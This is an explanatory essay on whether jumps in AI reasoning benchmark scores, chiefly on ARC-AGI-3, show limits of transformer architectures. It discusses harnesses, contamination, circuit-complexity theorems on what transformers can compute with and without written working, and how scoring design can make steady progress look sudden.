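# Do sudden jumps in AI reasoning scores tell us anything about the limits of current architectures?

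## What is in dispute, and the terms it needs

Developers and outside testers compare AI models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are sets of problems with a fixed way of marking. On reasoning benchmarks, a new model sometimes scores far above every model before it. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games, the best verified score under the organisers' own testing software rose from 7.8% in July 2026 to 62.7% in September. The one step in between was 30.2%, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, as the leading score in December.

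ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, shows the player a grid of coloured cells and a few permitted actions. It doesn't state the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people took.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the September record, and within days people were interpreting it differently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, focused on a second figure from the same evaluation, 99.9%, which Astra reached only with different software around it. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the system looked like a genuine advance, but said that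 nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the ability was or how the system worked.

Much of the dispute is about architecture, meaning the fixed design of a network as distinct from its size, training data and surrounding software. If a jump comes from ability that the architecture always allowed but earlier models built on it had not shown, then people who thought the architecture was near its limit were wrong. They may still be right if the jump comes from something else.

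### What a language model consists of, and what a new one changes

Most current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position draw on information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms each position separately. The stack outputs a probability for every possible next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

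A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass takes the same number of sequential steps on a hard problem as on an easy one. Much of the theory about what transformers cannot do starts from this fact.

Training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer does. In pretraining, the developer adjusts these weights to make the network better at predicting the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually follows. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can verify, such as calculations or code that must pass tests, and training makes the token sequences that led to correct answers more likely. A reasoning model is one that has learned this way to write out long working before it answers.

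The chain of thought is the model's written working, which Semafor's *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) likens to a scratchpad. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that each written step becomes input to the next forward pass, so the number of steps can grow with the difficulty of the problem even though the number of layers is fixed. Longer working takes more test-time compute, which is the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots the same model at several reasoning-effort settings, and the gains typically flatten as thinking time increases.

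A harness is the set of prompts, memory, tools and retries that a tester or company puts around a model. ARC Prize uses two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The "provider adapter" preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions so that earlier discoveries stay available. The model's weights are the same in both, but late in a game its input is very different.

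A "generation" of models is a commercial label with no agreed technical meaning. It usually refers to a release that the developer presents as a successor, often built on a new pretraining run. Because these runs are expensive, developers tend to save improvements in data, design and training for the same release. They then repeat the reinforcement learning on the new base model and adapt the harness to the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and announces an update to the company's coding harness alongside the model.

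The architecture may have changed too. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that part of Astra's network uses "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times within one forward pass. Sebastian Raschka, who has written a technical explainer on looped transformers, treats the claim about Astra as a rumour. If Kahn's report is right, Astra's score is poor evidence about what a standard transformer could have done. Either way, so much changed between the earlier score and Astra's that comparing them cannot show which change caused the improvement.

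### Three claims that all go by the name of a limit

People who say an architecture has hit a limit can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

A limit of an architecture can mean that the network cannot compute the answer, whatever its weights. Suppose someone shuffles five cups, swapping two at a time, and the task is to say where a ball under one of them ends up. Every swap acts on the outcome of the one before. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a study of a model that combines attention with recurrent layers (layers that update a running memory as they read), reports that transformers cannot solve state-tracking problems of this kind, but certain recurrent networks can. This result applies to transformers that answer without written working, on sequences of unlimited length, and rests on a standard assumption in complexity theory. *On the Expressive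 Power of Transformers* (2026) stresses that such results depend critically on depth, width, numerical precision and input length. They also depend on whether the model may use written working. In an idealised setting that Nwadike and colleagues describe, a transformer that may write out a given number of steps can simulate any computation of that many steps. A claim that transformers cannot do a task is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether written working is allowed.

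A different claim is that suitable weights exist but training does not find them. One example is parity, the question of whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A researcher can write a program for parity and translate it into transformer weights with the compiler in *ALTA* (2024), but a transformer that learns parity from short examples often fails on longer strings. Theorists have studied whether such weights exist far more than whether training finds them. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) calls much of the work "largely detached from learnability". *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that nothing guarantees a training algorithm would arrive at the transformers that earlier researchers had constructed by hand to carry out an optimisation procedure.

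The remaining claim, about efficiency, is that the network can learn the task but only with far more data or computation than a person needs. ARC Prize's definition of artificial general intelligence requires a system to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,098, enough to pay for about 2,000 such attempts. Most of the human fee pays for the tester's time. ARC Prize estimates that the brain's energy alone, priced as electricity, would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. The size of the gap depends heavily on what is counted, so anyone making a claim about efficiency has to say whether they are measuring money, energy, training text, or the number of tries.

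A jump in scores is better evidence about some of these claims than others. It can contradict the claim that training never finds a solution good enough for problems like those in the benchmark. It cannot contradict a theorem about inputs of unlimited length, because a benchmark contains a finite number of problems of bounded size. It is evidence about efficiency only if the tester also reports the resources the run used.

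### Rival explanations of a jump

Headroom is the explanation most favourable to the architecture. It means that a larger model, better pretraining data or more reinforcement learning brings out an ability that the same design could have supported earlier. A similar explanation is better use of the model at test time, where the weights can stay the same but the model gets longer to work, a memory, or the chance to test its guesses in code. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported a near-perfect score on the published games using models that were already on sale.

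A jump in scores may also come from the training data. In exact contamination, the data contains test questions or answers word for word. In soft contamination, it contains paraphrases or close equivalents, which a search for matching text will miss. Testers guard against both by withholding questions, with varying strictness. The questions in a semi-private set are unpublished, but testers have sent them to companies' models for scoring, so there is some risk of leakage. Testers have not sent the questions in a private set to any outside company's systems. ARC Prize's verified scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from a semi-private set.

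Keeping the test questions secret does not prevent targeted training, in which a developer trains a model on many tasks of the same type as the test but not on the test itself. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain style may have to reason through the fourth, while a model that has seen ten thousand may answer the next with something closer to muscle memory. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) warn of "new forms of benchmark contamination" when a model reasons best about the kinds of material its training covered.

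The last candidate is the test itself. A scoring rule that gives no credit until the whole task is complete can make steady improvement look sudden. Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys can hold scores down. Nwadike and colleagues note that correcting them has changed headline accuracy and the ranking of models.

The July dispute over Claude Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 is an example of these competing explanations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning. It also notes that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public, and so could have trained for the genre. Guanghan Ning, who maintains a private set of interactive puzzles called Witness, found a much smaller improvement over the previous Opus model on his set. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with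 common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern fitted training on genre-specific data. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak result on one odd game might be an isolated regression, and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. Ning later agreed that the gains were broader than the first account suggested, though still far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

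Kamradt and Ning can both be right, because a model can reason better in general and also have practised on similar puzzles. Practice on enough kinds of puzzle may be one way that general ability develops. Published comparisons can also combine several explanations for a jump. OpenAI's launch table for Astra lists the model's ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9%, obtained with OpenAI's own harness, beside the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the organisers' harness. The difference therefore reflects a change of software as well as a change of model. In the same table, a broad index of many tests, compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, rises only from 60.9 to 61.2, so the large gain did not extend to every kind of score.

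### Why a success and a failure do not weigh the same

One clean success is enough to disprove a claim that something is impossible. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize expected that the number of actions needed to solve a game would continue to separate people from AI, because a model might eventually solve the game but only after much more trial and error. With the harness that preserves its working, Astra then used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which disproves that expectation for games of this type.

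Failures are harder to interpret. In spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and sorted the errors into three failures of reasoning. In July OpenAI examined the low score of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and traced part of it to the test harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the record grew long, dropped the oldest moves as well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

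OpenAI had an obvious interest in that finding, and it did not rerun the two models that ARC Prize had analysed in the spring. The new score was also below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester, so the harness does not account for the whole shortfall. But a model that has to work out the game again at every turn will look like a poor reasoner in a replay, however well it can reason, and the score alone does not show why.

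A success is clean only if the answers had not leaked and the system that succeeded is of the kind that the claim was about. Success by a model with a code interpreter and a searchable memory refutes a claim about such systems, but does not show what the network could do alone. It also matters that somebody stated the claim precisely beforehand. Marcus, who has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, saw vindication in the compact algebraic notes that Astra wrote during its games. Someone who had expected language models to manage without special symbolic machinery could read the same notes as support, because a language model wrote them.

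If models built on several architectures all fail a task across different training methods, harnesses and budgets, and only one rival design succeeds, the most likely explanation is a limit in the architectures that failed. Even then, the next attempt might succeed, and only a proof can establish that no choice of weights would work.

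## Arguments and proofs about what transformers cannot do

Most claims that language models have hit a limit rest on arguments about how the models use their training data, how errors build up over a long answer, or what mathematics can capture at all. A few rest on theorems, which address the narrower question of which problems a network of fixed depth can solve on inputs of every length. People often cite the arguments and the theorems together, but a jump in scores has very different implications for each.

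### Retrieval in place of reasoning

François Chollet, who designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 and co-founded ARC Prize, has described a base model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. A prompt fetches the program that fits it best, and the model applies it. When a task resembles nothing in the store, the model has nothing useful to fetch. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which Chollet co-wrote, says that base models memorise patterns and interpolate between them, and cannot generalise to tasks they have never seen, "even when these tasks are elementary". As evidence, it notes that base models still scored poorly in March 2026 on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles take people about 30 seconds each.

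Too little computation could also explain those scores. A base model that answers at once does very little computation on each puzzle, so it might fail even if it could generalise. Reasoning models get more steps and do far better, but they have also had more training, so we can't tell from their success whether the base models lacked steps or training.

After OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, Chollet accepted that reasoning models can adapt to some new tasks. The newer claim is that they do so only when the base model already knows the domain well and answers can be checked exactly, as in programming and mathematics. On this view, reasoning models still depend on training for specific tasks, but that training now covers chains of reasoning instead of answers. The ARC Prize Foundation regards people's ability to reason, by contrast, as independent of what they know about a domain.

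That contrast is too sharp, because human reasoning also relies on familiar material. In the Wason selection task, a standard exercise in the psychology of reasoning, people do much better when the problem is about the legal drinking age than when it has the same logical form but is about letters and numbers. The difference may therefore be one of degree.

Defining what counts as knowing a domain is harder. If critics judge a model's coverage by whether it succeeded, no score could count against the claim, so someone has to specify in advance which tasks lie outside the training. ARC-AGI-3's designers attempted this by treating two games as too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. This test compares the games only with one another, not with practice games that a company may have generated for itself. A jump on ARC-AGI-3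 therefore counts against Chollet's claim only to the extent that the scored games also differ from those practice games.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, came to a similar view and calls what language models do "approximate retrieval". A database returns an exact copy of a stored record, while a language model produces something that resembles the records it has seen and may be wrong. Because a retrieved plan can look just like one the model has worked out, Kambhampati's group tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise in which an arm moves blocks one at a time to reach a target arrangement. The group then replaced the names of objects and actions with unrelated words but kept the rules the same, a change that makes no difference to a conventional planning program. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost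 none of the renamed ones.

When the group tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, the model solved nearly all the ordinary problems and about half of the renamed ones. The gap suggests that familiar wording still helped, but a system that only looked up similar plans should not have solved half the renamed problems. Kambhampati has since described reinforcement learning as a way of building an outside checker's verdicts into the model, which is close to Chollet's later position. He has also long recommended pairing language models with external programs that check their plans. A jump that depends on such programs therefore fits his theory quite well, while a jump by the network alone on problems that look unfamiliar would fit it badly.

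### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, led AI research at Meta for many years before leaving to build systems that plan with learned models of the world. In lectures from 2023 LeCun gave a short argument against any system that produces its answer one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, that these errors are independent, and that nothing can bring the answer back. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still acceptable is then

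(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 500, this is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. At 5,000 tokens it is effectively zero. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

The arithmetic is correct, but both assumptions are doubtful. Suppose the model makes no errors on 95% of questions but gets a fifth of its tokens wrong on the other 5%. The average error rate per token is still 1%, yet about 95% of the answers are right. So the average error rate is a poor guide to accuracy on long answers unless we also know how the errors cluster.

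Correction matters even more. If a model slips on one token in a hundred but repairs 99 of every 100 slips, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.0001 per token, and a 500-token answer succeeds about 95% of the time. Models can learn this habit through reinforcement learning, because a correct answer earns the reward even if the working contains a mistake and its repair. Reasoning models routinely write thousands of tokens, and at the same slip rate they would almost never reach a correct answer if every slip led to a wrong one.

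The compounding argument still holds for errors that the model cannot detect, and on a long task with no outside check these may ruin the result. A jump in scores doesn't refute the formula, because at 500 tokens, cutting the uncorrected error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the success rate from 0.7% to about 61%. A jump does count against LeCun's conclusion that the error rate can't fall far enough without a redesign, provided the improved model still produces its answer one token at a time.

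### An argument against every computer

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, whatever the design of the machine. They say human intelligence comes from a complex system made up of the organism and its natural and social surroundings. Such a system keeps changing, depends on context and has no stable set of possible states, so nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of it. They conclude that no computer can reproduce its behaviour, because computers can only run mathematical models.

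The formal part of the argument depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history matches the average over many parallel histories. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But the wealth of a single player who keeps playing shrinks by about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, and almost every player loses nearly everything.

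They then apply the idea to machine learning. Training minimises the average error on *n* known examples,

R̂ₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the model and ℓ measures how wrong its output is. Developers use this figure to estimate the error on future examples, which is legitimate if future examples come from the same distribution as the known ones. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life keeps producing new distributions, so that low error in training and testing guarantees nothing about what comes next.

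Landgrebe and Smith answer two objections at length. The first is that, by the universal approximation theorem, a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. They reply that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights, and that it assumes a fixed function to approximate. The second objection is that the brain is a physical system and a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. They point out that this is a conjecture about physics, and that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure.

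These are reasonable replies, but the positive argument has a gap, because the absence of a guarantee does not imply failure. People also meet situations unlike their past. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain copes with these without preparation, but they don't show that a machine would have to model a whole brain to cope equally well. Their gamble is also a poor illustration of unpredictability, because anyone who knows the two multipliers can predict the typical player's ruin. They accept that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, but in that case non-ergodicity alone doesn't prevent learning. The argument needs the stronger premise that human affairs lack patterns regular enough to learn, which is an empirical question.

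Because the argument applies to all computers, it gives no special reason to doubt transformers, and no benchmark score could refute it. Landgrebe and Smith also say that contaminated and badly built benchmarks weaken the case for general intelligence in machines without proving it impossible. They do make one prediction that a test could contradict, which is that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material" when evaluations use fresh, constantly renewed material. This is already false if taken literally, since most long prompts contain sequences that no one has written before. A more generous reading is that machines will fail on new kinds of problem, and strong scores on such problems would count against that prediction.

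### The case for headroom

The opposing argument is that a model's failure at any given date is weak evidence about the limits of its design, because the same design has repeatedly turned out to support abilities that earlier models lacked. The ARC Prize Foundation, despite its doubts about base models, describes a period after the transformer's publication in 2017 when benchmark scores kept rising "with no further architecture changes" as developers added data and computation. In 2022, researchers found that prompting a model to write out its reasoning also improved its answers.

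Predictions of what machine learning could not soon do have also held up poorly. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in 2022 that machine learning seemed unable to add long columns of numbers, and that AI that could fill in and verify the informal proofs in his papers was a long way off. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) quotes the passage and adds that he had failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves in under five years. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved or advanced 372 open problems. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) compared that day's results to more than three decades of progress in theoretical computer science, but noted that the model had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

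These results are hard to explain as retrieval. In November Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The model had no existing proof to retrieve, though it could have retrieved the methods. *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a proof that adapts a theory by Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases, then settles one with an argument about matrix rank and the other with diagonalisation, a technique Fortnow had surveyed in 2000. Human mathematicians combine known methods too. If "interpolation" includes finding a combination that experts had missed for more than 40 years, being restricted to interpolation is not much of a limit.

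Chollet's later position fits this better than his earlier one. Mathematics has an enormous literature, and proof checkers can verify results exactly, so it is the kind of domain where the foundation expected reasoning models to do well. In April the foundation predicted that companies would invest in such domains, including to produce new scientific knowledge. In the same document, it said that machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation through highly efficient adaptation were "still well outside our reach". Whether the autumn's proofs contradict this depends largely on how much they cost and how many attempts failed.

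Outsiders also can't be sure how much the systems behind the rising scores still have in common with the transformer of 2017. OpenAI has not released the model that wrote the October manuscripts, and *Fortune* reported in the autumn that GPT-6 Astra contains looped layers.

People have been bad at guessing where the limit lies, but their failed predictions don't show that no limit exists. They still disagree, as two complexity theorists did after looking at nearly the same results. On 24 November Fortnow judged the P versus NP problem "far out of reach for man or machine". The next day Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote of feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

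### What one forward pass can compute

The theorems use precise definitions, most of them from the study of circuits. A circuit is a set of simple gates wired together without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant and their size grows no faster than some power of the input length. These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs one when more than half its inputs are one. All the gates except NOT may take any number of inputs. A circuit for a million symbols may have far more gates than a circuit for ten, but the same depth limit applies to both.

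William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that TC⁰ circuits can simulate any transformer that answers in a single forward pass, so such a transformer cannot solve any problem outside TC⁰. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and internal numbers with roughly log *n* bits for an input of length *n*, which is enough to record a position or to average over all positions. Such proofs work by building a shallow circuit for each operation in a layer and then stacking the circuits. Because the number of layers is fixed, the total depth is also fixed, however large the model is and whatever its training data. David Chiang later extended the result in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) to numerical precision far beyond what any real computation would use, so more precise arithmetic would not remove the limit in practice.

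The shuffled cups can illustrate what this might rule out. This time there are five objects in a row, ABCDE, and the task is to read a list of *n* swaps and report the final row. Swapping places 1 and 2 gives BACDE. Swapping places 2 and 5 then gives BECDA, and swapping places 1 and 3 gives CEBDA. The order matters, because doing the first two swaps in reverse order gives EACDB instead of BECDA.

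A parallel machine can merge neighbouring rearrangements in pairs instead of going through the list one item at a time. Each pair combines into a single rearrangement, and the machine repeats the process on the results until one remains. A list of 1,000 items takes ten rounds and a list of a million takes 20. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but a circuit of constant depth eventually has too few layers for this method.

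Constant depth is enough to track four or fewer objects, because their rearrangements break down into simpler stages that amount to counting, which majority gates do well. Five is the smallest number for which this decomposition fails. Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth grows in proportion to log *n*. A constant-depth solution would make TC⁰ and NC¹ the same class. Complexity theorists expect them to differ, and if they do, no transformer of fixed depth can track five objects through lists of every length in one pass.

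Another limit does not depend on an unproven conjecture. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* places the one-pass transformer in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates, if its internal numbers keep a constant number of bits however long the input grows. Researchers have proved that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute majority, so a transformer of this kind cannot decide, at every length, whether a string contains more ones than zeros. Real models do use a fixed number of bits. But the survey describes constant precision as a less useful assumption for distinguishing kinds of transformer, because it prevents a network from spreading its attention evenly over an input that keeps growing.

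### What written steps add

The limits on what a transformer can compute change when it may write intermediate steps before answering. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a transformer gains as the number of steps grows with the input length *n*.

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
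| About log *n* | Only problems that need an amount of memory proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, and anything else solvable in about *n* steps |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

With the five objects, a model can write down the current arrangement after each rearrangement in the list, so each forward pass needs only the last arrangement and the next rearrangement. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so a small network can store the answer for each combination, and the model finishes in about *n* written steps.

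To write its *k*th arrangement, the model has to look up the *k*th item in the list. This is difficult because attention computes averages, so it yields counts as fractions of the current position. The number 3 might appear as 3/10 at one position and 3/25 at another. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by mapping a number *x* to the vector (*x*, 1, −*x*, −1) and scaling it to length one. Scaling gives the same vector even if the model has first divided all four entries by 10 or 25. The inner product of two such vectors is 1 when their numbers are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so attention can select the match.

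The margin is tiny, however. For 3 and 4 the inner product is about 0.997, and for 500 and 501 it is about eight trillionths less than 1. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention that always selects only the best match. It also assumes that each position can attend to earlier positions but not itself, and that each layer can normalise a chosen part of its vector. Ordinary attention would blend neighbouring items unless training made it extraordinarily sharp. Real models may look things up in other ways, but the construction shows that proving suitable weights exist can fall far short of showing how to find them.

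This example extends to all problems solvable in polynomial time because the model can simulate a general computer (a Turing machine) by writing one record per step, listing what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To read a memory cell, the model calculates the machine's current position from the earlier moves and finds the most recent record for that position. Other researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits Li and colleagues with a proof that transformers with a constant number of layers can solve inherently serial problems by writing out steps, even at finite precision. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* reports a 2026 result that transformers with standard attention and unlimited written steps can simulate any Turing machine.

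A polynomial number of steps can still be far too many. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction takes about *n*² steps, on an input of *n* symbols, to decide whether a network of one-way links contains a route from one point to another. For 10,000 symbols, that is on the order of 100 million written tokens, hundreds of times more than a context window of 256,000 tokens can hold. They say that so many passes through a large transformer would probably be intractable.

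### The conjectures in late 2026

TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ is still a conjecture, even though the autumn's proofs settled many old questions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* said in August that nobody had ruled out that TC⁰ contains everything solvable in polynomial time, a far larger class than NC¹. In November, *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) still stated that the limit on tracking five objects holds "unless" TC⁰ = NC¹.

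VP ≠ VNP doesn't help directly because it concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers, which may be much weaker than circuits that operate on individual bits. Fortnow writes that its proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. Lower bounds for unrestricted circuits on bits remain very weak. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the best known bound for a problem solvable in polynomial time as about 3.5*n* gates. Separating P from NP this way would take a bound for an NP problem that outgrows every power of *n*. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) extends a bound that grows slightly faster than *n* to particular versions of the satisfiability problem. No one has separated TC⁰ from NC¹ either, though this should be easier than separating P from NP because it only requires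 showing that shallow circuits are weak.

A widely held conjecture can also turn out to be false. Until October, many hardness results relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables, takes time at least 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* > 0. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that OpenAI found a faster algorithm, with a computer-checked proof, so those results no longer have that support. Similarly, if TC⁰ and NC¹ proved to be equal, the one-pass limit on tracking five objects would disappear, at least for transformers whose width may grow with the input. A proof that they differ would make the limit unconditional. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) makes the same point about any problem shown to lie outside uniform TC⁰.

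The result about written working depends less on the conjecture. Under Merrill and Sabharwal's assumptions, transformers that write out polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, whether or not the smaller complexity classes are equal. The classes need to differ only for the further claim that writing out steps lets a transformer solve problems it could never solve in a single pass.

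### From theorems to trained models

The models behind the recent jumps on reasoning tests write long working before they answer, so their success cannot contradict the theorems about what a transformer can compute in one pass. A network that repeats its layers a fixed number of times still has constant depth, so the theorems still cover it. If the number of repetitions grows with the input, the theorems no longer apply, even if the network writes no working.

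The one-pass limit may have little practical effect on tracking objects. If a network needs four layers for each round of merging, 80 layers would give it 20 rounds, enough for a list of about a million rearrangements. The theorem would still hold, but few users would notice the limit. The limit is more serious for problems that no one knows how to split into parallel parts, such as finding the output of an arbitrary circuit, where each step may have to wait for the one before.

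Even if such weights exist, training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their limits on what a transformer can express also limit what it can learn, but that their positive results don't guarantee that it can learn a solution. A jump in scores can provide evidence that it can. If neither leaked answers nor a change of harness explains the jump, then training has found weights that solve the problems, at least at that size.

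*The Lagrangian Brain* shows that training can fall far short of what a transformer can represent. Its experiments trained transformers with two and six layers to track rearrangements of five objects, along with a looped transformer that repeated its layers more often on longer lists. On lists of 40, a length covered in training, none was exact more than 14.4% of the time. The theorem can't explain this, because it sets no limit at any particular length. Six rounds of pairwise merging are enough for 64 items, so the six-layer network might have had sufficient depth, and the looped network's depth was not fixed. The transformers also failed on easier tasks that TC⁰ does contain, including parity and tracking three objects. Beyond the training length they were exact on at most three lists in a thousand, while an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, made no mistakes. If a later six-layer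 transformer tracked five objects through 40 rearrangements in one pass, it would violate no theorem, but it would show that the architecture can do more than these training runs achieved.

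## How scoring and test design can turn steady progress into a jump

A score can rise abruptly while the ability behind it improves steadily. If a test gives credit for a ten-step problem only when every step is right, and the steps succeed or fail independently, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the problems. At 85% per step it solves 20%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Scoring each step separately would show a rise from 80% to 95%. The effect is larger for longer problems, as in LeCun's argument about compounding errors.

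### Questions of similar difficulty

The choice of questions can have a similar effect, even on a test of one-step problems. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gives the probability that someone answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the person's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates weaker from stronger test-takers. The curve is S-shaped. Far below the difficulty, extra ability hardly changes the result, and the same is true far above it. Most of the movement happens in between.

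The score on a whole test follows this curve if all the questions have the same difficulty, and climbs more gently if the difficulties vary. The table compares a test whose questions all have difficulty 0 with one whose questions are spread evenly over difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Every question in both tests has a discrimination of 2.

| Ability | All questions equally hard | Difficulties spread out |
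|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 30% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 70% |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same curve to whole benchmarks. It gives each model a single capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The slope is steep when the benchmark's problems are similar in difficulty. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

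Data that Epoch AI published to explain the index show this pattern in real scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini and o3 scored 130, 137 and 144 on the index, each about seven points above the last. On a mock version of the AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, they scored 7%, 47% and 84%. On FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems, they scored 1%, 1% and 10%. The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini therefore looks like a leap on the AIME but no progress on FrontierMath.

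Faulty questions can also distort the curve. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the first version of FrontierMath's three lower tiers. If every answer to a faulty problem is marked wrong, a perfect model would score 57%, and correcting the test would raise its score to 100% with no change to the model.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

ARC-AGI-3 measures how few actions a player needs, and its scoring rule magnifies improvements near the human level. The ARC Prize Foundation calls the measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level that a model completes, it scores

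(*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is a human baseline. Ten people tried each game, and the baseline is the action count of a middling finisher on that level, for example the third-best of five. A model that needs four times as many actions as the baseline scores 6.25%, one that needs twice as many scores 25%, and one that matches it scores 100%. Without the square, the same three models would score 25%, 50% and 100%. The foundation chose the square because it thought half marks too generous for a player who takes twice as many actions as a person.

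Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first carries 1/15 of the weight, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A model can earn slightly more than 100% on a level by beating the baseline, but its score for the game can't exceed the combined weight of the levels it completed.

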